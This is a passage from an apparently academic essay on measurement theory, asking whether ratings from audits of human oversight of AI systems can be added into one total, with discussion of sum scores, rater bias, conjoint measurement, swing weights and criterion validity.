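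This result has two limits for an audit. It compares groups, so one system with a total of 15 may still be better than another with 16. It is also only approximate for most models of ratings with several levels, though Sijtsma and colleagues report that in simulations the errors were minor and mostly affected neighbouring totals, such as A's 16 and B's 15.

The third condition is easy to break in an audit. If the auditor uses the same training manual to rate both Competence and Record keeping, a well-written manual raises both ratings, so the ratings correlate even among systems of equal quality. An auditor who forms an opinion of the company on the first morning can have the same effect.

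The three conditions also rule out negative correlations between dimensions. Across systems A, B and C, Information and Authority to stop correlate at −0.87. With only three systems, this could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence for a single latent variable.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have recently argued about how much people assume when they add up scores. McNeish and Wolf started the dispute with a factor analysis of 301 students' scores on six tests of cognitive ability. Factor analysis explains the correlations between scores by one or more latent variables and estimates each score's loading, which is how strongly it depends on them. A plain sum ranks people exactly as a factor model would if every score had the same loading and the same amount of error. McNeish and Wolf conclude that anyone who adds up scores should have to justify those restrictions, as with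 any other statistical model.

In their example of what can go wrong, two students both had a sum of 28. When they let the loadings differ, one student scored 1.43 standard deviations above the average and the other 0.88 below it. The first had done well on the three verbal tests and the second on the three speed tests, which had low loadings.

Widaman and Revelle defended the sum. They argued mainly that summing items doesn't assume equal loadings. If a single latent variable drives the items, the sum is a reasonable score whatever the loadings are, and the loadings matter for calculating its reliability. They also objected to the example, since the six tests were built to measure two abilities and no single score suits them. McNeish and Wolf's analysis supports this objection. A model with two latent variables fitted far better than a model with one, and within the two sets of three tests,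 plain sums shared 99% and 96% of their variance with the weighted scores. In a later comment, *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, Widaman and Revelle accuse McNeish of misrepresenting several of their claims.

Sijtsma and colleagues then argued that the ordering result justifies the sum under a wide range of models. In simulations where they knew the true value of the latent variable, the plain sum often came closer to it than an estimate with fitted weights did, particularly if the sample was small or the fitted curves had the wrong shape. They had looked for cases where the sum did better, so the simulations don't show how common such cases are. Still, an auditor with few systems has little reason to prefer weights estimated from those same systems.

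McNeish replied, in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, that he had no major disagreement with the content but worried that researchers would take the paper as permission to skip the checks. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) answered in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that responsible use of a sum often requires first showing that a latent-variable model fits. They added that such models usually fit poorly when researchers test them seriously, so some misfit has to be tolerable, and that a sum can also be useful because it predicts something. The two sides mostly disagree about how to score items whose structure is known, so neither offers much help to an auditor who has never checked the structure.

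### Why nine or twelve companies are too few

Suppose an auditor has rated twelve companies on five dimensions with levels from 0 to 4. The extended Rasch model has 20 step difficulties and 12 company qualities. One of these 32 numbers only fixes the zero point, which leaves 31 to estimate from 60 ratings. With nine companies, there are 28 to estimate from 45 ratings.

Mokken's conditions require no such estimates, but the auditor still has to check them. To check one dimension, the auditor usually groups the companies by their sum on the other dimensions and sees whether ratings on that dimension rise from group to group. Twelve companies make only three groups of four, so one unusual company can create or hide a drop.

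Correlations are just as uncertain. If two dimensions correlate at 0.6 across twelve companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the dimensions may be almost unrelated or nearly interchangeable. For the same correlation, the interval would be −0.11 to 0.90 with nine companies and 0.46 to 0.71 with a hundred.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) states that a valid factor analysis requires more than 100 cases. Estimates from even larger samples can still be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half, and measured them again in the other. On the AdvBench benchmark, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. This rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that pull extreme estimates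 towards typical values.

More cases don't help much if they resemble each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that the usual statistics may not carry over from people to language models, partly because developers release only models that did well in internal tests. Auditing five of a company's products instead of one has a similar problem, since the same managers and policies probably shaped all five.

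### What the larger AI datasets show

There are enough language models to test whether safety is a single thing, at least for their behaviour under test prompts. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results in HELM Safety, a public ranking that averages several benchmarks into one score. On three of the four relevant datasets, nearly every model passed nearly every prompt, which left only HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable prompts.

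Stewart and colleagues fitted models with different numbers of latent variables to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest. The best model with one latent variable gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. A model with three variables, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted text, gave them 77%. The gain is modest, but the three-variable model also had fewer fitted parameters. The researchers conclude that the HarmBench score doesn't isolate one tendency.

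Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed results across benchmarks for the 134 language models with complete data. One latent variable explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures how often it answers harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If a developer makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, its scores rise on the first two benchmarks and fall on the third, so its average can stay the same while its behaviour changes a great deal.

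*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same capability ranked models consistently, but those for refusal, safety detection or bias often had correlations near or below zero. The paper does not attribute this to poor construction, because many safety concepts may naturally have several dimensions. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds that one latent variable accounts for 75% of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models.

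With fewer cases, an apparent common factor can arise by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on benchmarks for AI agents. In a rank-based analysis, the strongest common component explained 40.8% of the variance. Random data of the same size produce components about as strong, so the paper does not infer a latent safety factor.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) is closer to an audit because its data are ratings on several dimensions. It compares safe models with versions altered to stop refusing. Ratings of how concerning the behaviour was differed clearly between the two groups. Ratings of how realistic the scenario seemed depended strongly on model size and not on safety, so adding the two ratings would mix safety with size. None of these studies rated human oversight, but they give an auditor no reason to assume that "safety" is one quantity.

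### Why high consistency is not proof

Many researchers check a sum with a single number, Cronbach's alpha. For k dimensions it is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the dimensions' variances / variance of the total).

If the dimensions rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the dimensions do separately, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers often accept a scale with an alpha of 0.7 or more.

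Alpha doesn't show how many things the dimensions measure. For example, an audit might have six dimensions of equal variance, three about information and three about authority. If the correlation is 0.8 within each set and zero between the sets, alpha is 0.74, even though the dimensions measure two unrelated things. The six tests that McNeish and Wolf used had an alpha of 0.72, although they measured two abilities.

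Alpha can also mislead an auditor about which dimensions to keep. In the invented audit, alpha is −0.71 because Authority to stop is negatively correlated with the other dimensions. Without Authority to stop, it is 0.84. Test makers routinely drop items that don't fit the rest, and for a reflective scale that can be sensible. Here, dropping Authority to stop would remove the one dimension on which A is dangerously weak, and A would lead B by 15 to 12.

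### Ten platforms at a global bank

High consistency can also come from the raters. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports how a global bank's innovation laboratory compared ten platforms for building AI agents. Vendors gave live demonstrations that the laboratory had helped them prepare. A panel of technologists, architects, developers, subject experts and business staff then scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, including memory, planning, ease of use and explainability.

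The panel did this for three kinds of work: credit risk, answering questions from retrieved documents, and process automation. The laboratory averaged the scores over raters and kinds of work, then added the nine averages with equal weights. The totals, out of 90, fell into three tiers.

| Tier | Platforms and totals |
|---|---|
| 1 | H2O.ai 69.2, Google 67.1, Microsoft 63.0, Writer 63.0, Letta 61.7 |
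| 2 | Glean 43.0, CrewAI 41.6, UiPath 41.4 |
| 3 | Portia AI 37.0, Squid AI 32.0 |

Cronbach's alpha was 0.98. Eight of the nine dimensions had a rank correlation of at least 0.93 with the total, and the ninth, ease of use, had one of 0.66. Ali and colleagues attribute this consistency to a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression pulls the separate ratings together, rather than to a single latent variable. They think that abilities as different as managing memory and supporting communication protocols shouldn't correlate so closely in products of such different origins. In their judgement, the nine dimensions measured about one and a half things, much of it the quality of the demonstration.

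The data can't prove this reading, because the same people scored all nine dimensions after the same demonstrations, and a halo would produce similar scores to a real difference in quality. Some vendors may have better engineers, which would improve both memory and protocol support. The raters also distinguished at least one dimension from the rest, since they gave Microsoft a low 5.00 for ease of use.

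Much of the consistency also comes from the large gaps between tiers. If we recalculate from the published scores of the top five platforms alone, alpha falls from 0.98 to 0.68, and the correlation between memory and protocol support falls from 0.87 to −0.31. Five platforms are too few for precise figures, but a bank choosing among the leaders can't rely on the alpha for all ten.

Ali and colleagues also tested other weights. A governance-first version doubled the weights for evaluation and explainability, raised the weight for protocol support by half and halved the weight for ease of use. A developer-first version doubled the weight for ease of use, raised the weight for tool use by half and halved the weights for evaluation and explainability. No platform changed tier in either version, but some changed rank. With the developer-first weights, Writer rose to 63.7 and Letta stayed at 61.7,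 so both passed Microsoft, which dropped to 61.1 and fifth place. UiPath moved from eighth to sixth.

The stable tiers are weaker support for the totals than they seem. When all dimensions rise and fall together, changing their weights hardly affects the tiers, whether the cause is real quality or a halo effect. Adding the scores also contributes little to the tiers, because the first-tier platform dominates the second-tier one in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. The three exceptions are all due to ease of use. The panel's discussion produced the same ranking as the totals, but Ali and colleagues concede that this isn't independent evidence, because the same people produced both.

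### Separating strict raters from weak systems

Unlike Cronbach's alpha, which compares dimensions, inter-rater agreement measures how closely different raters agree on the same dimension of the same system. One common statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement doesn't rule out a halo, because a polished demonstration can impress every rater.

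The bank's laboratory kept only the averages, so nobody can calculate how well its raters agreed. Readers of an index that publishes only the average of its reviewers' grades can't calculate agreement either. Ali and colleagues infer from the decimals that between about three and ten people scored each platform. If the lenient raters missed some of the demonstrations, the platforms shown in them lost points for reasons unrelated to their quality.

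Suppose one rater gives systems A, B and C scores of 4, 3 and 2 for Information, and a stricter rater gives them 3, 2 and 1. The raters agree on the order but disagree on every score. This doesn't distort the comparison if both rate all three systems, but it does if the lenient rater rates only A and the stricter one rates only B.

The many-facet Rasch model corrects for this by giving each rater a severity. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend it for scores that AI models give to other models' answers. For an audit, the model compares the probabilities of two neighbouring levels, k and k − 1:

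ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − s − τk.

Here θ is the quality of the system, δ the difficulty of the dimension, s the severity of the rater and τk the extra difficulty of step k. If an average rater is equally likely to give a 2 or a 3, a rater one unit stricter who gives one of those two scores will give the 3 only 27% of the time. The auditor estimates the severities and qualities together, which requires keeping each rater's scores separate. The raters must also have scored some of the same systems, or be linked through other raters who did. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether low scores come from a strict rater or a weak system.

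Katoch and colleagues fitted a related model to MT-Bench, an older test in which GPT-4 judged the answers of other language models. GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers and models from its own developer. Correcting for such biases changed the order of about one pair of models in ten. The researchers had to add a separate term for the developer preference because, unlike severity, it helps some models and not others.

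A halo that all raters share is harder to remove. The many-facet model assumes a single quality θ, which Katoch and colleagues list as a limitation, so it would count the shared impression as part of that quality. Changing how the ratings are made is a better remedy. Ali and colleagues recommend using evidence specific to each dimension, such as logs instead of a vendor's account, and rating different dimensions in separate sessions or with separate groups of specialists. They also propose pass-or-fail requirements before any scoring. If dimensions still correlate strongly when different people have rated them from different evidence, a halo is a much less likely explanation. In the invented audit, one auditor gave all fifteen ratings, so nobody can tell how strict that auditor was or how much a good impression of A raised the 4s it received.

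## Can the weights be derived from stated trade-offs?

Dimensions that measure different things can still share a total if someone is willing to trade one for another. For example, a tenant who would pay £50 a month for ten more square metres has valued floor space in the same unit as rent. A total of audit ratings can likewise be based on what a particular decision maker would give up on one dimension to gain on another. The total is justified if those trade-offs really are the decision maker's own and hold up when tested.

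To compare A with B, the decision maker only has to decide whether raising Authority to stop from 1 to 3 is worth giving up one level each of Information, Competence and Time to act. If it is, they prefer B. But a total that also ranks systems nobody has seen yet needs a value for every level.

### How choices can yield measurements

Additive conjoint measurement is a theory of how to get such values from comparisons. The decision maker only has to say which of two combinations is better, or that they are equally good, and doesn't have to say how much better. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* traces the theory to Debreu (1960) and to Luce and Tukey (1964).

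Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* gives the example of a consultant choosing an office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he would want 88% in return for the same five minutes. Both increases offset the same loss, so 70, 78 and 88% are equally spaced in value to him, even though the first increase is 8 percentage points and the second is 10. An analyst can build a whole scale with equal steps by repeating this process.

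The aim is to find a value function vi for each dimension i, such that system x is at least as good as system y exactly when

v1(x1) + … + vn(xn) ≥ v1(y1) + … + vn(yn).

If the comparisons meet certain conditions, these functions exist and are interval scales with a common unit, which a meaningful arithmetic mean requires.

One condition is that the comparisons cover every pair of systems and are never circular. Another is independence, which means that a rating two systems share does not affect which of them is better. The table below adapts an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot to the invented audit. A decision maker has ranked nine imaginary systems that differ only in Information and Authority to stop, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

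| | Information 2 | Information 3 | Information 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Authority 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Authority 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The ranks satisfy independence, because more Information is better in every row and more Authority is better in every column. Even so, no values for the levels can reproduce them:

- The system with Authority 2 and Information 3 (rank 7) beats the one with Authority 3 and Information 2 (rank 8). The step from 2 to 3 is therefore worth more on Information than on Authority.
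- The system with Authority 3 and Information 4 (rank 2) beats the one with Authority 4 and Information 3 (rank 3). The step from 3 to 4 is also worth more on Information.
- The whole move from 2 to 4 should then be worth more on Information as well. But the system with Authority 4 and Information 2 (rank 4) beats the one with Authority 2 and Information 4 (rank 6).

These ranks violate a condition called double cancellation. If the decision maker swaps ranks 4 and 6, the contradiction disappears. Values of 0, 2 and 4 for the three levels of Authority and 0, 3 and 6 for those of Information then reproduce all nine ranks. When three or more dimensions matter and the matching condition described next holds, double cancellation needs no separate check. But independence becomes more demanding, because it must hold for groups of dimensions as well as single ones.

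Solvability requires that the decision maker can find exact matches, as the consultant did with 78% and 88%. In its strongest form, enough of one thing must be able to offset any shortfall in another. Bouyssou and Pirlot show how demanding this is with the example of a firm that could invest in software or in cocaine. Some level of profit would have to make the two equally attractive. A weaker form is enough for the theory. It requires an exact match only where one level offers too much and another too little.

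An audit with five levels usually fails even the weaker form, because no level lies between 3 and 4. Gonzales notes that the standard theories require solvability on every dimension, which rules out applications where some variables have only separate levels. In the corrected table, the value of Information 4 could be anything between 5 and 7 without changing any rank, so the step from 3 to 4 could be smaller or larger than the step from 2 to 3. An auditor can avoid this problem on Time to act by measuring it in seconds, but Authority to stop has no obvious equivalent.

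The last condition, named after Archimedes, rules out a level so good that no number of equal steps would reach it, as would happen if full power to stop a system were infinitely valuable. A scale with five levels meets this condition automatically.

Without exact matches, an auditor can still use the comparisons to limit the values. The five dimensions have 20 levels above 0, each with an unknown value, and each comparison gives an inequality between sums of these values. Bouyssou and Pirlot recommend linear programming to check whether any set of values satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, the decision maker has to reconsider some answers. If many do, the auditor can check whether all of them put B above A. If so, that ranking is justified even though the values remain uncertain.

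### Building the total step by step

Analysts seem to use the matching procedure rarely, according to Bouyssou and Pirlot. It requires comparing imaginary options, and an error in an early match carries over into later ones. Analysts usually use multi-attribute value analysis instead, asking people directly how large the differences are. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) explains the method to British officials.

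The analyst first values the levels within each dimension. The worst level gets 0, the best gets 100, and the others get numbers whose differences reflect differences in value. These differences need not be proportional to differences in the physical measurements. In the manual's example of office space, extra area is worth a lot at first but much less beyond about 250 square metres. The analyst then checks the numbers against each other, since a 20-point gap should be worth half as much as a 40-point gap.

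People who find numbers difficult can use the MACBETH method. They describe the difference between each pair as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. A computer program looks for scores that fit all the answers and, if there are none, helps people revise them.

These questions assume that people know how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a thirsty person on a hot day who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee, but strongly prefers either to no iced drink. An observer can see which drink the person picks but not how strong the preference is. Morton considers strength of preference a natural enough idea to use. But value analysis relies on people to report it, where conjoint measurement would derive it from their choices, so the reports need to be checked.

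Suppose the decision maker in the invented audit compares the written descriptions and judges the four steps on each dimension equally valuable. The levels then get 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The original numbers also had equal steps, but nobody had judged those steps to be equally valuable.

Next, the analyst checks that the decision maker can value the levels of one dimension without knowing the ratings on the others. This is called preferential independence, and the example assumes for now that it holds.

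The values still need a common unit, because 25 points on Record keeping may be worth less than 25 points on Authority. Most analysts use swing weights to set one. The decision maker imagines a system at the worst level on every dimension and picks the one dimension they would most want to raise to its best level. They give that swing 100 and score the others relative to it, so a swing half as valuable gets 50.

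When a group sets a weight, the Department for Communities and Local Government recommends that each member first write one down without discussion. The group then looks at the spread, and those with the highest and lowest weights explain their reasons. After a general discussion, the decision maker or a few senior participants decide the weight.

In the invented audit, the swing from 0 to 4 on Authority to stop is the most valuable and gets a weight of 100. Information gets 80, Time to act 60, Competence 40 and Record keeping 20. The analyst multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights, which is 300.

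| Dimension | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | 100 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| Information | 80 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Time to act | 60 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Competence | 40 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Record keeping | 20 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| **Weighted average** | | **73.3** | **75.0** | **63.3** |

B now leads, whereas A led the plain sum by 16 to 15. A's extra levels of Information, Time to act and Competence are worth 20, 15 and 10 weight points, for a total of 45, while B's two extra levels of Authority are worth 50.

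The lead is narrow. If the swing on Information were worth 100 instead of 80, A and B would tie, and few people could confidently choose 80 over 100. The manual reports that results are often remarkably insensitive to weights, partly because scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together. That gives little reason to trust the ranking of A and B, since A is ahead on three dimensions and far behind on a fourth.

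The weights are untested until the analyst works out the trades they imply and asks the decision maker whether those trades are acceptable. With these weights, one level of Authority (25 points) is worth as much as one level each of Time to act and Competence (15 + 10). The whole range of Record keeping, from no records to perfect ones, is worth one level of Information. A decision maker who rejects either trade has to change the weights or the level values.

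A total can also leave out something that matters. The manual describes a family choosing a toaster by this method. A Tefal scored highest, with 70 points to a Kenwood's 61, but the parents bought the Kenwood. The Tefal was too long for their small kitchen, and size was not one of their criteria.

### Is information worth as much when nobody can stop the system?

Preferential independence is the assumption most likely to fail for oversight, because information may be worth less to an overseer who can't act on it. To check whether this affects the total, the auditor can ask the decision maker to compare two imaginary systems that differ only in Information and Record keeping.

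| System | Information | Record keeping |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 4 |

Suppose X and Y both score 4 for Authority to stop. The decision maker will probably choose X, because its overseer can see trouble and end it. Now suppose both score 0. X's overseer can't act on the information, but Y's good records at least let investigators find out afterwards what happened and who should be compensated. The decision maker may well choose Y.

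An additive total cannot reproduce both choices. The difference between the two totals is

[Inf(4) − Inf(1)] − [Rec(4) − Rec(1)],

where Inf and Rec are the weighted values of the levels. Authority has cancelled out, so the total must favour the same system both times. With the weights above, the difference is 60 − 15 = 45 points in favour of X, whatever the overseer may do. No other weights or level values would help, because the formula has the same form for all of them.

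Health economists face a similar problem when they value extending a life. They multiply the years added by a factor for their quality, which gives the quality-adjusted life year. They don't use a weighted sum of the two because, as Morton points out, an extension of zero years is worthless however good the health.

A sum can sometimes replace a product. If the value of oversight were Information times Authority, and neither could be zero, adding their logarithms would give the same ranking. This fails if Authority can be zero, because zero has no logarithm. It also fails if a third dimension, such as Record keeping, keeps its value when the overseer loses the power to stop the system. The choice between X and Y tests whether it does.

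Analysts disagree about how serious such failures are. Bouyssou and Pirlot call independence an almost universally accepted assumption but say it is easy to find cases where it is inadequate. For instance, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They also report that many authors blame nearly all such failures on badly chosen dimensions.

On that view, the auditor should redesign the dimensions before giving up on adding scores. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests merging two dimensions that depend on each other. Information and Authority could become one dimension called power to intervene, and the decision maker would value each combination of levels directly. Suppose A's combination gets 20, B's 70 and C's 55, and the merged dimension has a weight of 180. The totals become 50.3 for A, 72.0 for B and 58.0 for C, so A drops to last place.

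This works only if the new dimension is independent of the rest. Competence and Time to act probably also matter less when nobody can stop the system. Merging all four would leave 625 combinations to value, which is too many for most decision makers.

The manual also suggests rejecting any system below a minimum level, because independence may hold among the systems that remain. In the invented audit, a minimum of 2 for Authority to stop would exclude A. B dominates C, so the decision maker would no longer need weights. The manual considers the additive model adequate for most government applications, particularly if the bottom of each scale is the lowest acceptable level, which is plainly not the case on the invented rubric for Authority to stop.

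### Weights are rates of exchange

In an index that adds, the ratio of two weights is a rate of exchange between units of two dimensions, and it depends on those units. If the total is w1·x1 + … + wn·xn and a system loses one unit on dimension j, it must gain wj/wr units on dimension r to restore the total. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) therefore argues that it is a mistake to choose weights for such an index by asking how important each dimension is, as many people who build indices do.

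They illustrate this with an index of sustainability that includes national income (GDP) and the percentage of species a country protects. Suppose €100 million of extra GDP makes up for one percentage point less protection. If the index uses GDP per head instead, the same trade might be €100 per head, and the weight on GDP has to change. Scaling each variable relative to the leading country doesn't solve the problem. The €100 million is a thousandth of the highest GDP, while the €100 is about three thousandths of the highest GDP per head, so the weight still depends on which measure is used, even though the importance of national income hasn't changed.

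The same thing can happen in the invented audit. Suppose an analyst rescales each dimension so that the worst of the three systems gets 0 and the best gets 100, as many indices do, but keeps the weights of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If the analyst leaves out Record keeping, on which all three are equal, A now gets 64.3, B 60.7 and C 35.7. A leads again, although neither the ratings nor the weights have changed.

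The reversal happens because the swings have become smaller. The 0 to 100 scale for Authority to stop now covers only the two steps from level 1 to level 3, so its weight should fall from 100 to 50. The scale for Competence now covers a single step, so its weight should fall from 40 to 10. The correct weights for Information and Time to act are 40 and 30. With all these corrected weights, B leads again by 65.4 to 61.5. Record keeping gets a weight of zero because the systems don't differ on it, which doesn't mean records are unimportant.

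The toaster family had the same discussion. The father cared most about even toasting, but every toaster on the shortlist toasted evenly, with only small differences, so they gave evenness half the weight of price. Someone who answers "How important is safety?" has no such range of differences in mind, and Bouyssou and Pirlot say that in an additive model it makes no sense to ask whether one dimension is more important than another.

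Weights can express importance under other rules. For anyone who wants to use them that way, Munda and Nardo recommend rules based on pairwise majority voting. If the original five weights count as votes, A beats B by 180 to 100, because A is ahead on Information, Time to act and Competence. The same weights favour B when they are used as rates of exchange, so an issuer who publishes weights without saying which they are hasn't explained the ranking.

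For an additive index, Munda and Nardo accept only weights derived from trade-offs. The decision maker considers two cases that differ on two variables and adjusts one variable until the cases are equally good. With n variables, n − 1 such matches determine all the weights. Munda and Nardo call the method very complex in practice and warn that it requires interval or ratio scales and no uncertainty about the scores. Swing weighting is easier, but it yields the same kind of weight only if people think about the swings. Asking people directly about trade-offs can reveal whether they did.

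The European Commission's Joint Research Centre similarly tells developers in its training slides to read weights as trade-offs, not as degrees of importance. It also warns that an arithmetic mean makes indicators perfectly interchangeable. In its example, a country scores 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation, an average of 6.7. One more point raises the average to 7.0 whether it is added to drinking water, which is already good, or to sanitation, which is terrible.

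JRC also wants the indicators to correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.8 before they are averaged, because averages of weakly correlated indicators depend heavily on the method and its assumptions. In the invented audit, where Information and Authority to stop correlate at −0.87, whether A or B wins depends on the weights. A total based on trade-offs doesn't require correlations in JRC's range. Nicer car interiors usually cost more, as the Department for Communities and Local Government notes, but a buyer can still value comfort and price separately. Low correlations do make it more important to get the trade-offs right.

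### Whose trade-offs count?

A buyer choosing a system for its own use can use its own trade-offs. A published audit also serves regulators and the people the system affects, who may value the dimensions differently. Suppose the weights used so far belong to a regulator. The buyer mainly wants faults caught before they disrupt work, while members of the public want someone to be able to stop the system and want records they can use in a complaint. Each group divides 300 points among the five swings.

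| Group | Authority | Information | Time | Competence | Record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 63.3 |
| Buyer | 50 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Public | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 |

The regulator and the public prefer B, and the buyer prefers A. Averaging the three sets of weights gives A 76.1 and B 75.0. A scores higher, although two of the three prefer B, because the buyer favours A by a wide margin. Whether strong preferences should outweigh a majority is a political question, and anyone who averages the weights decides it without any discussion.

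The Department for Communities and Local Government calls the choice of whose preferences count "ultimately political". It suggests aiming for the informed preferences of people as a whole, as far as anyone can measure them, and asks analysts to address the question openly. If a group can't agree on weights, the manual recommends carrying several sets through the analysis, because people who disagree on weights sometimes still agree on an option. All three groups here rank B above C, as they would with any positive weights, because B dominates C. An auditor could publish that result and leave the choice between A and B to each reader.

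Some decisions need a single answer, such as whether a regulator should approve a system. If a law gives a public body the power to decide, that body can set the weights for everyone, just as it can set a safety threshold that not everyone would have chosen. It should say which swings it compared, who took part and why it settled on these weights, so that others can challenge them. People can then accept the total as official policy on trade-offs without sharing the preferences behind it. A private auditing firm or research group has no such mandate. It can publish a total based on its own trade-offs if it labels them as its own, but its readers have no reason to adopt them.

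A mandate determines whose trade-offs count, but it doesn't make them additive. If the body's members would choose X over Y when the overseer can stop the system, but Y over X when nobody can, no set of weights will represent their judgement.

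## Does the total predict outcomes?

A total of audit ratings could be justified by how well it predicts outcomes. Car insurers use age this way. They charge young drivers more because young drivers crash more often, and this works whether or not age measures anything deeper. Similarly, if systems with higher totals turn out to be better overseen, a buyer can rely on the total without believing that one latent variable lies behind the ratings or agreeing with anyone's trade-offs between dimensions. Test makers call the outcome used for the test the criterion, and a score's success in predicting it criterion validity.

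In the invented audit, the criterion could be the share of serious errors that an overseer stops before they do harm. The total would have to predict this share for systems that weren't used to design it, and do so better than any single dimension does. If the rating for Authority to stop predicted the share just as well, the auditor could publish that rating instead of the total.

### What a validation study needs

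Suppose an auditing firm has rated 200 systems on the five dimensions. It then plants 50 known errors in the output of each system and counts how many the overseer stops in time. Whether the results can justify a total depends on four things:

- The criterion has to be independent of the audit. The staff who plant and count the errors shouldn't know the ratings or reuse the auditor's evidence. Otherwise the firm is partly predicting its own opinion.
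- The firm needs enough cases to tell a real relationship from luck, and the cases have to be reasonably separate. Two hundred systems from five developers tell it much less than 200 systems from 200 developers.
- The firm has to test the total on held-out cases. It can use 100 systems to choose the dimensions, level values and weights, but it should report how well the finished total does on the other 100. Any rule looks too good on the cases that shaped it.
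- The predictions need calibration if anyone will read them as absolute figures. If the firm claims that a total of 16 goes with stopping 80% of errors, held-out systems with that total should stop about 80% on average. A buyer who only wants the best of three bids can do without this, but a regulator who sets a minimum total can't.

### Dawes's case for equal weights

The best evidence for simple sums comes from psychologist Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). It examines five studies in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, and compares their predictions with three kinds of weighted sum. The first gave every variable the same weight. The second used random weights but counted each variable in the right direction. The third used regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases, and Dawes reports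 how well those weights predicted new ones. The table shows the correlation of each prediction with the outcome.

| Outcome | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
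| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

In the top row, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 questionnaire scores to predict which of 861 patients would be diagnosed with psychosis. In the next two rows, graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other graduate students from ten variables, such as test scores and ratings by peers. The fourth row concerns an admissions committee in Oregon, and its figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 students. In the last row, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, using a formula that the experimenters had set and the participants had to learn.

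Equal weights did better than the average person in every row, and better than regression in all but the first of the four rows where Dawes gives both. Regression can do worse because it can mistake accidents of the sample for real differences in importance. Dawes says fitted weights start to do better than equal ones at roughly 15 or 20 cases per variable. Regression did much better in the psychiatric study, which had 78 patients per score, while the study of grades had nine students per variable. By this rule, an audit with five dimensions would need roughly 75 to 100 systems before fitted weights did better than equal ones.

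Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In his starkest example, doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival time. An auditor's separate ratings may likewise contain more information than the auditor's overall impression.

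All these comparisons are between a sum and a person's unaided judgement, so Dawes gives an auditor a good reason to prefer the sum to that judgement. He didn't compare sums with a published profile, or with rules that don't let a high rating on one dimension make up for a low rating on another.

### Why a sum can beat its parts

Dawes includes a short derivation that shows when adding helps. The ratings must first be standardised, which means rescaling each dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation of the sum of n dimensions with the criterion is then

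(r1 + … + rn) / √(n + n(n − 1)r̄),

where r1 to rn are the correlations of the dimensions with the criterion and r̄ is the average correlation between dimensions.

Suppose each of the five dimensions correlates at 0.3 with the share of errors stopped. If the dimensions correlate at 0.2 with each other, their sum correlates with that share at 1.5/√9 = 0.5. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other, the sum's correlation is only 0.33, because the five ratings mostly repeat the same information. The high consistency among dimensions that supports a latent variable therefore makes the total less useful for prediction.

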